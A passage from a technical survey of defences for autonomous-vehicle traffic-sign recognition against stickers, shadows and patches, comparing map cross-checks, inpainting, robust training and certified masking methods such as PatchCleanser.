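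The median delay in that variant was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 650 metres in that time, so the method can currently be used to review a drive afterwards but is too slow to stop a car from obeying a false sign.

These tests concern familiar objects in odd places, whereas a stickered stop sign at a junction is in the right place but misread. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a monitor better suited to that case, since it can check a scene against the road layout, the traffic rules and the planned route.

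A vision-language model can also read the sign itself, as a check on the main classifier. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GTSRB signs with shadows cast to cause misreadings. The shadows cut the accuracy of two ordinary classifiers from about 95% to 56% and 23%, while a vision-language model trained on signs stayed near 98%. The training was essential, because without it six vision-language models scored between 1% and 31% on clean signs. If a trained model ran alongside the main classifier, a disagreement between them could raise an alarm.

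Some evidence suggests that similar knowledge can go into a faster network. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used a vision-language model to help train ordinary classifiers. The researchers attached two printed bars to a real speed limit 35 sign and photographed it from four distances. Four classifiers trained this way classified it correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 with the usual training.

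Despite both results, the second reader can still be fooled. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats patches as a threat to driving systems built on vision-language models, and cites earlier work in which patches on road signs misled such models from a range of angles.

### Maps and recorded sign positions

A map is the source least affected by tampering with the sign. If the map gives the limit as 35 and the camera reports 85, the two conflict however convincing the altered digit looks. A record of sign positions can also reveal an attack that hides a sign, because the record shows a stop sign at a junction where the detector reports none. Lidar could support that check by detecting a flat, reflective plate where the camera finds no sign, although it could not read the plate.

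*MobilBye* (2019), a study of signs projected from a drone, suggests that a navigation app such as Waze could map every traffic sign, so that cars could check their camera readings against the map. It also suggests giving signs a digital signature that authenticates their type and location. A sign map needs far less storage than reference photographs, but it would not reveal graffiti that leaves the reading unchanged.

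Maps go out of date, and even a small error rate can produce many more false conflicts than real attacks. If a fleet passes 10,000 signs, the map is wrong about 1% of them, and someone has tampered with one, the map check produces 101 conflicts, of which 100 are false. A position error of a few metres can add more false conflicts by matching the car to a slip road beside the motorway.

Roadworks are harder still, because their temporary speed limits are meant to differ from those on the map. If a car ignores every limit that isn't on the map, it will drive past road workers at the road's usual speed. If it makes an exception for temporary signs, an attacker can fool it by putting up a fake one.

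A crowd-built speed-limit database may not be independent of the cameras it is used to check. If thousands of cars with the same recogniser misread a taped 35 sign as 85, the database could record 85 as the limit. Checking against the database would then fail to catch the same misreading in later cars.

### Which source to trust

When two sources conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. In the phantom experiments, the Tesla reacted to projected images that its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have confirmed as solid objects. Nassi and colleagues think this probably reflects a "better safe than sorry" policy. Ignoring the camera whenever the other sensors disagreed would have avoided the needless braking, but could also make a car ignore a real pedestrian whom only the camera had detected.

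More sources narrow down the explanation. The table shows which checks should conflict with the reading, judging by how each one works.

| Case | Successive frames | Shape, colour and text | Real-object check | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop sign read as 45 | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes |
| 35 with tape, read as 85 | Possibly | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Stop sign shown briefly in an advertisement | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes |
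| Genuine 80 mounted over a 30 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Genuine temporary 30 on a road mapped as 80 | No | No | No | Yes |

If the shape and the map both contradict the classifier, the classifier is probably wrong. But if only the map conflicts with the classifier, the sign could be either a fraudulent 80 or a legitimate roadworks limit. Cones, barriers and workers would make roadworks more likely, and a vision-language model might recognise them, but an attacker can put out cones too.

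## Removing and repainting suspect regions

A vehicle still needs a correct reading of a sign after a detector warns that the sign may have been tampered with. Input sanitisation tries to recover that reading by removing the suspected tampering from the image before it reaches the classifier.

A false alarm does less damage than a mistaken repair because it leaves the image unchanged, and the vehicle can ignore it or check it against a map. Once software has changed the image, the classifier cannot distinguish the altered pixels from those the camera recorded. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 clean signs. If it only raises an alarm, the classifier's original readings of those 50 signs are still available. If the software repaints the flagged regions and the classifier then misreads ten of the signs, the defence has caused ten errors when there was no attack.

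### From smoothing to rebuilding the sign

Sanitisation methods differ in how much of the image they replace.

| Operation | Pixels it changes | Content it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | All pixels or those in suspect areas, usually slightly | None |
| Filling | Every pixel in the suspect region | Plain black or grey |
| Inpainting | Every pixel in the suspect region | A prediction from the surroundings |
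| Rebuilding | Every pixel of the sign | A complete new sign |

The simplest smoothing methods process the whole image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to a few levels. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* compares them on GTSRB. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the four classifiers.

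| Operation | ResNet-18, clean signs | ResNet-18, RP2 stickers | ViT-B/16, clean signs | ViT-B/16, RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | +8.7 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.0 | −4.7 | +0.5 | +9.0 |
| Median filter | −4.8 | −5.8 | −2.6 | +7.4 |

None of the three operations helped both classifiers against stickers, and all three made both worse at reading signs with adversarial shadows. A carmaker would have to test each operation on its own network and could still lose accuracy against a different attack.

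LGS, which darkens areas with many sharp edges, is more selective. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, tested it on GTSRB signs with patches covering 5% of the image. It raised a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 45.1% to 83.6% against patches of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced, but only from 29.5% to 52.3% against realistic stickers. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 97.4% to 95.8%. The images were large, scaled to 256 by 256 pixels, and LGS would probably reduce accuracy more on small, distant signs.

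Filling removes the patch completely but leaves a hole, which can cause errors in a classifier trained on whole signs. ResNet-50 classified 73.9% of the signs correctly when Chen and Wei blacked out the regions they had located, and 92.9% when they inpainted those regions instead.

The most extensive repair is to rebuild the whole sign. *Detection of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* does this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Passing altered signs through it raised a recogniser's average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.641, a large gain that still leaves many errors. Redrawing the whole sign can also change a digit that the sticker didn't cover, a risk shared by Ersü's autoencoder.

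### Locating and inpainting in one system

Chen and Wei's method, RLID, trains patch detection and repair together. An encoder turns the image into features, which two decoders use to locate the patch, one by its outline and the other by the area where features are abnormally strong. Their combined output is a mask M̂, which should be 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

Patches usually cover less than 3% of the image, so a network that marked nothing would be right about 97% of the pixels. To prevent this, the training penalty treats the two kinds of error differently:

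max(0, M̂ − M) + α · max(0, M − M̂)

M is the true mask. The first term penalises marking a clean pixel and the second penalises missing a patch pixel. If α were 30, missing one patch pixel would carry the same penalty as wrongly marking 30 clean ones.

A third decoder repaints the marked region. It starts by adjusting each value v there to match a narrow ring around the region:

v′ = σ_ring · (v − μ) / σ + μ_ring

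Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the suspect area, and μ_ring and σ_ring are those of the ring. Suppose the suspect area has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the ring, on white sheeting, has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A dark value of 0.1 in the suspect area then becomes 0.7. Replacing the ring's statistics with those of the whole image lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 87.4%, probably because the rest of the image includes background and other colours.

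The decoder then fills in the detail. Training compares its result with the clean original, pixel by pixel and by the internal features of another classifier, VGG19. Deeper features get more weight because a patch's effect grows as it passes through a network. Another network penalises results that look artificial.

Chen and Wei first trained the system to locate patches, since a bad mask would make the inpainter repair the wrong place. They used the 2,500 largest GTSRB training images and tested on 800 images covering all 43 classes. The attacks were Brown and colleagues' patch, LaVAN, and "Meaningful Stickers", which searches for harmful places to put realistic stickers. Each attack covered 5% of the image. The table gives accuracy without and with RLID.

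| Test images | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.4% → 95.5% | 90.6% → 90.6% | 97.0% → 96.4% |
| Meaningful Stickers | 29.5% → 83.9% | 49.6% → 79.9% | 35.9% → 78.3% |
| Patch of Brown and colleagues | 45.1% → 92.9% | 11.9% → 90.5% | 19.4% → 89.5% |
| LaVAN | 50.8% → 92.9% | 2.1% → 88.6% | 22.8% → 87.9% |

These are the strongest results for sanitisation on traffic signs, and RLID adds few errors on clean signs, about 15 in 800 with ResNet-50. However, Chen and Wei trained RLID on examples of the attacks they tested. It also worked when trained on one kind of computed patch and tested on another of similar shape, but it did much worse on patches with unfamiliar shapes or smoother edges. Chen and Wei added every patch digitally and left out signs smaller than 90 by 90 pixels, so the results are little evidence of how well RLID handles printed stickers seen from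 far away.

RLID was less successful when the system also had to find the sign. Chen and Wei tested a YOLOv4 detector on 50 images from TT100K, a Chinese collection of street photographs, cropped so that the signs appeared larger. The detector's mean average precision was 0.89 on clean images and between 0.18 and 0.25 under the three attacks. RLID raised it to between 0.44 and 0.51. Chen and Wei attribute the weaker result to larger images and more distracting backgrounds.

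### Repainting with a diffusion model

RLID's inpainter learned from a few thousand signs. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise in many small steps. Such models learn from very large collections of photographs, so they can repaint many kinds of scene.

An earlier defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the whole image and then uses a diffusion model to restore it. Kang and colleagues found that this fails against patches because the noise needed to remove a patch also destroys the scene. With a moderate amount of noise, though, the model restored the scene well but the patch badly, and repeated restorations differed most within the patch. DIFFender uses those differences to locate the patch.

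DIFFender adds noise to the image and has the model predict the clean version in a single step, once with a text prompt and once without. It subtracts one prediction from the other, averages the differences over three repetitions and masks the areas where the average is large. It then enlarges the mask slightly to cover the patch's edges. The same model repaints the masked region using the full sequence of steps. This takes several times as long as the search, so DIFFender does it only when it has found a patch. Kang and colleagues tuned the prompts on only eight attacked images.

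The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy on general photographs from ImageNet with patches covering 5% of each image. For the first two attacks, the researchers computed the patches with the defence in place.

| Test images | No defence | Region set to zero | Region repainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 86.3% | 91.4% |
| Patch of Brown and colleagues | 0.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| LaVAN | 8.2% | 66.8% | 71.9% |
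| Realistic stickers in harmful positions | 39.8% | 48.0% | 53.5% |

Kang and colleagues chose only photographs that the classifier originally read correctly, so the defence caused the 8.6% error rate on clean images. Repainting the suspect region gained about five points over setting it to zero, compared with 19 for RLID on signs. Repainting may help more on signs because a hole could remove part of the only symbol that matters, while a photograph of a dog with 5% missing still shows most of the dog.

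Larger patches are harder to repaint because they leave less of the original image to work from. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), an extended account of DIFFender, reports 88.3% accuracy when patches covered 5% of the image, 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. In a physical test on ten kinds of everyday object, DIFFender raised accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9% when the camera faced the object directly. Neither the original account nor the extended one includes a test on traffic signs.

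### Covering patches for a vision-language model

NutVLM, by Peng and colleagues, protects vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes. It builds on NutNet, which looks for image blocks that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. NutVLM extends this method by classifying each image as clean, attacked with a patch, or attacked with faint noise across the whole image.

To separate the two attacks, NutVLM measures how concentrated the copying errors are:

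C = c · (1 − H)^0.8

Here c is the share of the total error in the largest connected group of bad blocks, and H is the entropy of the errors, scaled from 0 to 1. H is high when the errors are spread evenly. If the largest group holds 40% of the error and H is 0.5, C is about 0.23. If the largest group holds 10% and H is 0.95, C is about 0.009. NutVLM treats an attack as a patch attack if C exceeds 0.02.

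It covers patches in grey without repainting them. To counter faint noise, it leaves the image unchanged and adds words to the model's instructions, chosen to bring the text closer to what another model, CLIP, detects in the scene.

Peng and colleagues tested the patch defence on mandatory, prohibition and warning signs, using the driving model Dolphins. GPT-4o-mini graded whole answers, so the scores do not measure the share of signs that the model read correctly. The defence raised the average score across clean images and four attack strengths from 52.48 to 56.31 out of 100, and the score at the strongest level from 50.86 to 53.64. The gains are small, but the attacks also did little damage, since the undefended model scored only 55.57 on clean images.

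Peng and colleagues also tried covering the patch with a warning marker instead of grey. The average score fell to 49.18, below the score with no defence, apparently because the marker distracted the model. Content a sanitiser adds can therefore do harm, even when it covers the right place. The complete system processed 0.44 frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 32 metres between frames.

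### When the sticker hides the digit

In the hardest case, a sticker covers the first digit of a speed limit sign, leaving only a red ring and a 0 visible. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 all look the same outside the sticker.

An inpainter works only from the visible pixels, what it learned in training and perhaps some random numbers. None of these depends on which digit is under this particular sticker. The inpainter therefore paints a 3, a 5 or an 8 with the same probabilities whatever the true limit is, and a larger network or more training cannot make its choice depend on the hidden digit.

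Training can provide a better guess. If 30% of such signs are 30s, 50% are 50s and 20% are 80s, the best strategy is to paint a 5 every time, which is right half the time. An inpainter that paints each digit as often as it occurs produces a realistic mixture of signs, but is right only 38% of the time (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²).

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a general version of this trade-off. They define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as

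U = (1/2πe) · e^(2h/d)

where h is the entropy of the original image once the damaged one is known, and d is the number of values to restore. No method can reduce the uncertainty of its errors below U, and a method with perfectly realistic output has at least 2U. For example, suppose the plausible values of one hidden pixel follow a bell curve with variance v. Painting their average gives an error with variance v. Painting a random plausible value gives 2v, because the true value and the painted one both vary around the average. The theorem concerns continuous pixel values, so the factor of two does not apply directly to misread digits.

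Repainting can still help when the visible part of the sign is enough to identify it. If a sticker covers the O on a stop sign, the octagon and the other three letters still identify the sign, and repainting gives the classifier a complete sign like those it was trained on. This may explain much of RLID's success, since a patch covering 5% of the image often leaves the symbol readable. When a sticker covers only part of a digit, the visible part may also be enough to identify the digit. But if the missing digit comes from a map, the vehicle can use the map's speed limit directly, and painting it onto the sign adds no information.

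A plausible wrong digit is more dangerous than a visible gap because it hides the problem. The classifier may read a neatly painted 8 with high confidence, and a later check for odd textures would find nothing. *HalluGen* (2025) describes such plausible but incorrect content as a basic failure of generative models that occurs even without an attacker and is difficult to detect.

Speeding is also a worse error than driving too slowly. Suppose driving needlessly slowly past such a sign carries a penalty of 1 and driving above the limit a penalty of 20. With the shares above, painting a 5 every time gives an average penalty of 6.2, because the car speeds on the 30% of roads limited to 30 and goes too slowly on the 20% limited to 80. Treating the digit as unreadable and driving at 30 gives an average of only 0.7. To do this, the system must record that the region is missing and mark the reading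 as unreliable, as well as blanking the region, because an ordinary classifier given a black or grey gap must still choose one of its known signs.

An inpainting model may paint the wrong digit even when it is given the sign's type and value. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) masked 5,182 whole signs in TT100K, had eight models repaint them, and checked the wording with text-recognition software. The two models that accept no text instructions got the wording right 0.2% and 0.0% of the time. FLUX.1 Fill, a large commercial model, was given the sign's type and value and got it right 44.2% of the time. Li and colleagues' own model, which is also given a standard drawing of the sign adjusted to the colours and angle in the photograph, got it right 91.1% of the time.

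Li and colleagues repaint signs to create training data, and they consider generating a wrong digit more harmful than generating nothing. Using their method as a defence would be circular, because it needs the sign's content as input before it can repaint the sign. It also takes 8.8 seconds per sign.

Their tests also show that similarity to the original is a poor measure of a repair. One version of their model matched the original pixels more closely than the full version but got the wording right only 66.1% of the time. The same caution applies to RLID. Chen and Wei's repaired images had a structural similarity of 0.966 to the clean originals, but the attacked images already scored 0.935, even though ResNet-50 misclassified more than half of them.

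### Training the classifier to tolerate tampering

Another approach leaves the image unchanged and trains the classifier to depend less on details that an attacker can exploit. LAMDA, the method in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, does this with text descriptions of signs. It needs no attacked images and does not check for tampering.

Before training, a vision-language model describes the shape, colours and symbols of each type of sign. A text encoder turns these descriptions, and separately the signs' names, into lists of numbers called prototypes. The classifier then trains on clean photographs to minimise

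L = L_class + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The second compares the image's features with every description and rewards a closer match with the right one. For example, suppose the similarity is 0.8 with the right description and 0.6 with the only other one. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives scores of 8 and 6, so the right description has a probability of e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or 88%, and training pushes this higher. The third term trains the classifier to treat similar names as close, so that "speed limit 30" is closer to "speed limit 50" than to "no entry". Both weights, λ and μ, are 1. After training, the researchers discard the prototypes, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

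The table shows accuracy on attacked GTSRB images with ordinary training and with LAMDA. The light attack imitates interference from sources such as sunlight and headlights.

| Classifier | RP2 stickers | Shadows | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.4% → 54.8% | 61.4% → 73.9% | 75.8% → 79.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 55.3% → 60.4% | 56.7% → 65.9% | 73.8% → 76.1% |
| Swin-T | 66.9% → 69.1% | 71.1% → 74.4% | 75.6% → 76.6% |
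| ViT-B/16 | 58.9% → 60.8% | 68.1% → 76.3% | 71.1% → 75.4% |

LAMDA improved every result in the table, as well as accuracy on clean signs. On LISA, the American collection, it also helped all four classifiers against all three attacks. None of the nine other defences compared was as consistent. The content of the descriptions also mattered, since replacing them with irrelevant text made ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed signs fall by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5.

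But the gains against stickers were small. On GTSRB, the improved classifiers still misread between 31% and 45% of the stickered signs. The researchers computed the attacks on other networks (transfer attacks), so an attacker with access to the LAMDA classifier might do better.

LAMDA doubled the number of correct readings in a physical test on a stickered speed limit 35 sign. This result is more encouraging, but the test was very small. The two printed bars covered about 19% of the sign, and the camera was never more than 4.6 metres away, while a car needs to read a sign from much farther away. A tolerant classifier also can't read a digit that a sticker hides completely. Because LAMDA raises no alarm, the vehicle would need a separate detector to tell that the sign had been altered.

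## Guarantees from covering parts of the sign

The detection and repair rates reported so far apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. A certified defence has a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size. The proof relies on covering part of the image with a plain square, called a mask. If the mask hides the whole patch, the classifier receives the same pixels whatever the attacker printed, so the attacker cannot influence its reading.

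The patch's location is unknown, so the defence places masks all over the image and classifies the image once with each mask. At least one mask covers the patch completely. Identifying the result from that mask is hard because the attacker may control the results from all the others. With a sticker on a stop sign, the classifier might output "speed limit 45" under 35 masks and "stop" under one, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

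Certified detection guarantees that the system either reads the sign correctly or raises an alarm, while certified recovery guarantees a correct reading. Detection is easier to prove, but Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, point out that an attacker can then force the system to raise alarms constantly and never give a reading. Preventing a reading may be enough for an attack on a stop sign to succeed.

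### Detecting a patch by disagreement

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) built a certified detector in *Minority Reports Defense*. They protected 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits against patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels by sliding a 7-by-7 mask across each image one pixel at a time, which gives a 22-by-22 grid of readings. The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so it covers the patch completely at nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3-by-3 block in the grid.

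The system examines every such block. A block votes for a label if all nine of its readings agree on it, and otherwise abstains. If only one label receives votes, the system returns that label, and if two or more do, the system raises an alarm.

Suppose every block votes for the right label on the clean image. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one block contains only readings taken with the patch covered, so it still votes for the right label. The system raises an alarm if the patch makes another block vote for a wrong label, and otherwise returns the right label.

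The full version is less strict. For each block, it drops the lowest of the classifier's nine confidence values, averages the rest, and counts a vote if the average exceeds a threshold. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a high threshold gave 92.4% accuracy on clean images but certified only 43.8% of them. A low threshold certified 77.6%, but accuracy fell to 78.8% because more clean images set off alarms. McCoyd and colleagues found that the defence barely worked unless they trained the classifier on partly covered images.

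Sliding the mask one pixel at a time is expensive, requiring 676 readings for a CIFAR-10 image. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, cut the cost about a hundredfold by masking the network's internal features instead of the pixels. In an ordinary network, a single patch can affect most of the features. They therefore used a network in which each feature depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. In each direction, a patch can then affect at most

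(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

features, where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the area each feature depends on, and s the spacing between those areas. With a 32-pixel patch and a spacing of 8 pixels, that is eight features. The system extracts the features once, then repeats only the inexpensive final step with a different block of features removed each time. It raises an alarm if any confident reading differs from the original one.

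The narrow view lowers accuracy. At the setting where PatchGuard++ certified 39.0% of ImageNet photographs, it classified 60.9% of clean ones correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 80%.

### Recovering the reading with two masks

*PatchCleanser* describes a method of certified recovery that works with any classifier. Its set of masks must meet a covering condition: for every position the patch could take, at least one mask covers it completely. To limit the number of masks, PatchCleanser uses larger ones and moves them in larger steps. For a patch p pixels wide and steps of s pixels, each mask must have a width of at least

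m = p + s − 1

On a 32-by-32-pixel image, masks placed in steps of 5 pixels must be 9 pixels wide to cover a 5-pixel patch wherever it is. They start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, with the last one moved back to fit inside the image. A patch that starts at column 12 ends at column 16, so the mask over columns 10 to 18 covers it. Using the same six starting points for the rows gives 36 masks.

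PatchCleanser then reads the sign in up to three steps:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the readings agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose reading differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add every mask in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all these readings match the first mask's reading, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

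For example, suppose a patch makes a classifier read a 30 sign as 80. Under 34 of the masks, it still reads 80. Mask A covers the patch, and the classifier reads 30. Mask B leaves a corner of the patch visible, and the classifier reads 70. When PatchCleanser adds mask A to mask B, the patch is fully covered and the reading changes to 30, so PatchCleanser rejects 70. With mask A in place, the patch stays hidden whatever the second mask covers, so every reading is 30 and PatchCleanser returns 30.

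PatchCleanser's guarantee holds only if the classifier can identify the sign with two masks on it. To certify an image, researchers take a clean photograph with a known label and classify it under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. If every prediction is correct, PatchCleanser will return the correct label whatever patch an attacker adds within the size limit.

The proof is short. Let A be a mask that covers the patch. With A in place, the image is identical to the clean one under the same masks, so the reading is correct with any second mask. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways:

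- Step 1 returns a label only if all single-mask readings agree. The reading under A is one of them and is correct, so the label is correct.
- Step 2 returns mask B's label only if every second mask gives the same reading. A is one of the second masks, and the reading under A and B together is correct, so B's label is correct.
- Step 3 cannot return a wrong label. If the most common label were wrong, A's reading would differ from it, so step 2 would test A. All the readings with A in place are correct, so step 2 would already have returned the correct label.

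The certificate requires the true label, so a car cannot certify a sign it sees on the road. Certified accuracy, measured on labelled test images, is a lower limit on the system's accuracy on those images under the worst possible attack. The true accuracy may be higher, because the system may still classify an image correctly under every real patch even if the image fails certification.

In one test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser's accuracy under attack was 77.2%. It fell to 69.9% when the attack ran for twice as many steps and tried ten patch positions instead of one. A stronger attack might lower it further, but never below the certified accuracy of 63.6%.

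### Results on German traffic signs

An earlier experiment with house numbers showed that small symbols could be hard to certify. With a standard network, PatchCleanser classified 96.6% of clean digits correctly but certified only 0.9% of the images. Training the network with Cutout, which hides random squares of the training images, raised the certified share to 65.3%.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on GTSRB. The attacker was allowed one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, which is 5 by 5 pixels on a 32-by-32 image or 20 by 20 on a 128-by-128 one. The defense used 36 masks, applied singly and in all 630 pairs. An image is certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all 666 combinations.

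They trained two classifiers, each once in the normal way and once with "mask-aware" training. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test images.

| Classifier and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, PatchCleanser | Certified | With patch, no defence | With patch, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
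| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, PatchCleanser certified almost nothing and made the readings of patched signs slightly worse, because the masks themselves caused errors. When Saxena and colleagues put a single mask on the image, the small network's error rate was about 3% for masks at the border but 50% to 59% for the four masks over the centre. A central mask can hide the digits of a speed limit, and then 30, 50 and 80 look the same. One wrong reading among the 666 prevents certification, and none of the 651 speed-limit images was certified.

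Training cannot remove this problem completely. If two signs with different labels look identical under some pair of masks, the classifier must give both masked images the same label, so at most one of the signs can receive a certificate. A sticker that hides a digit creates the same ambiguity, but the masks can hide more of the sign. The patch covers 25 pixels, while a 9-by-9 mask covers 81 and a pair of masks covers up to 162. The masks could be as small as the patch if they moved one pixel at a time, but this would require 784 masks and 307,720 combinations.

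Mask-aware training teaches the classifier to make use of whatever remains visible. It covers every training image with two of PatchCleanser's own masks and minimises the average of

ℓ(f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y)

Here x is the image, ⊙ mᵢ means covering it with mask i, f is the classifier, y is the true label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong reading. The first mask comes from the 16 masks nearest the centre half the time and from all 36 otherwise, so it is one of those 16 in about 72% of cases, compared with 44% if every mask were equally likely. The second mask is a random choice from all 36. PatchCleanser's procedure does not change, so the proof still holds.

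The gain of more than 50 percentage points in certified accuracy is large, but the comparison favors the new method because the normally trained classifiers were not trained on covered images, whereas PatchCleanser's designers use Cutout by default. The house-number results suggest that Cutout alone might have closed much of the gap. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved on random Cutout by training with the masks that are hardest for the classifier.

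It is also unclear how far the gain extends to speed-limit signs, because the study gives no separate certified accuracy for them after mask-aware training. The other 1,349 images make up 67% of the test set, so overall certified accuracy could be 60% even if no speed-limit signs were certified.

The defence reduces accuracy on clean signs. The normally trained ResNet-50 without PatchCleanser misread about 16 of the 2,000 clean images, while the mask-aware version with PatchCleanser misread about 126. A car meets far more clean signs than patched ones, so these extra errors could outweigh the benefit.

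### What the guarantee assumes

The patches in the table were weaker than the strongest attacks the certificate covers. Saxena and colleagues put each patch at a random position and adjusted it for 100 steps to fool the classifier without PatchCleanser. The undefended classifiers still read at least 70% of the patched signs correctly. An attacker who chose the position and accounted for the masks would probably do better. For the mask-aware ResNet-50, accuracy on these images under the strongest permitted attack is between the certified 60.0% and the measured 85.7%.

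The size limit allows a fairly large single sticker. If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills the image, the patch can be about 9 centimetres square, which is larger than McAfee's two-inch strip of tape. Because software scales each crop to the same size, the sticker's share of the image stays roughly constant as the car approaches. But a spray-painted tag across the sign, or stickers covering a fifth of it, would exceed the limit. There may then be no mask that covers the whole alteration, and the proof no longer applies.

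The designer must therefore choose the maximum size before knowing the attack. Overestimating it is fairly safe. In *PatchCleanser*, doing so barely affected accuracy on clean photographs, although certified accuracy gradually fell. Shape also matters, because a long strip of tape can extend past a square mask even if its area is small. With masks of six different shapes, PatchCleanser can cover any upright rectangle that occupies up to 1% of the image. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49.8% for these rectangles, compared with 68.2% for square patches of the same area.

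Several separate stickers, like those in the 2017 stop sign attack, also fall outside the guarantee unless one permitted patch could contain them all. PatchCleanser can be extended to two patches by using two masks wherever it normally uses one. A certificate then requires the classifier to be correct under every combination of up to four masks, or 66,711 combinations for a set of 36 masks. The extra masks also leave less of the sign visible. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

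All the patches on GTSRB were digital. The proof assumes that an attacker changes only the pixels inside one square. A real sticker can break that assumption by casting a shadow or reflecting sunlight onto the rest of the sign. It might also make the object detector draw its box slightly to one side, which would shift the entire crop. A mask somewhat larger than the sticker would hide a narrow shadow but would not correct a shifted crop.

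The certificate also covers only the crop, so it offers no protection against hiding attacks. Separate certified methods exist for object detectors. However, Xiang and colleagues found in their survey that existing proofs cover only parts of a vehicle's perception, and none extends from the camera to the driving decision.

With a sample of 2,000 images, the certified accuracy is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because photographs of the same physical sign may tend to pass or fail together. Saxena and colleagues trained each classifier only once per method, so the results do not show the variation between training runs.

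No set of masks can detect a genuine 80 sign mounted over a 30 sign, because the classifier outputs 80 under every mask that leaves the digits visible.

### The cost of many readings

PatchCleanser needs all 666 readings mainly during testing. In a car, it needs only 36 if they all agree. Each reading that disagrees requires more, up to 666 in the worst case. If one reading takes a millisecond and the computer makes them one at a time, a sign takes between 36 and 666 milliseconds, while a camera that captures 25 frames per second delivers a new frame every 40 milliseconds. An attacker could also slow the system down with a patch that makes many readings disagree, even if the final reading is correct.

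Times on ImageNet are longer because the networks are larger. One network took 16.7 milliseconds per photograph on its own and 672 milliseconds with PatchCleanser and 36 masks. A car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in 672 milliseconds. Using four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. A car could check only some of the frames or make several readings in parallel.

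*PatchCleanser* also describes a faster procedure that compares masks with different readings two at a time. The system applies the current candidate and a second mask together. If the new reading matches the second mask's, the second mask replaces the candidate. Otherwise, the system discards the second mask. On a certified image, the system never discards a mask that covers the patch, because adding another mask doesn't change the reading. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 comparisons and 71 readings in total. Certified accuracy is the same as with the original procedure, but accuracy on clean images is slightly lower.

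In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round. They arrange the masks so that a fixed number of them, such as six, cover any possible patch. If the readings disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. They report higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, but they prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that the voting rule withstands an attack. Suppose there are 40 masks, and the classifier correctly reads 30 under the six that cover the patch. If the patch makes it read 30 under one more mask and 80 under the other 33, no label appears exactly six times, and the system returns 80.

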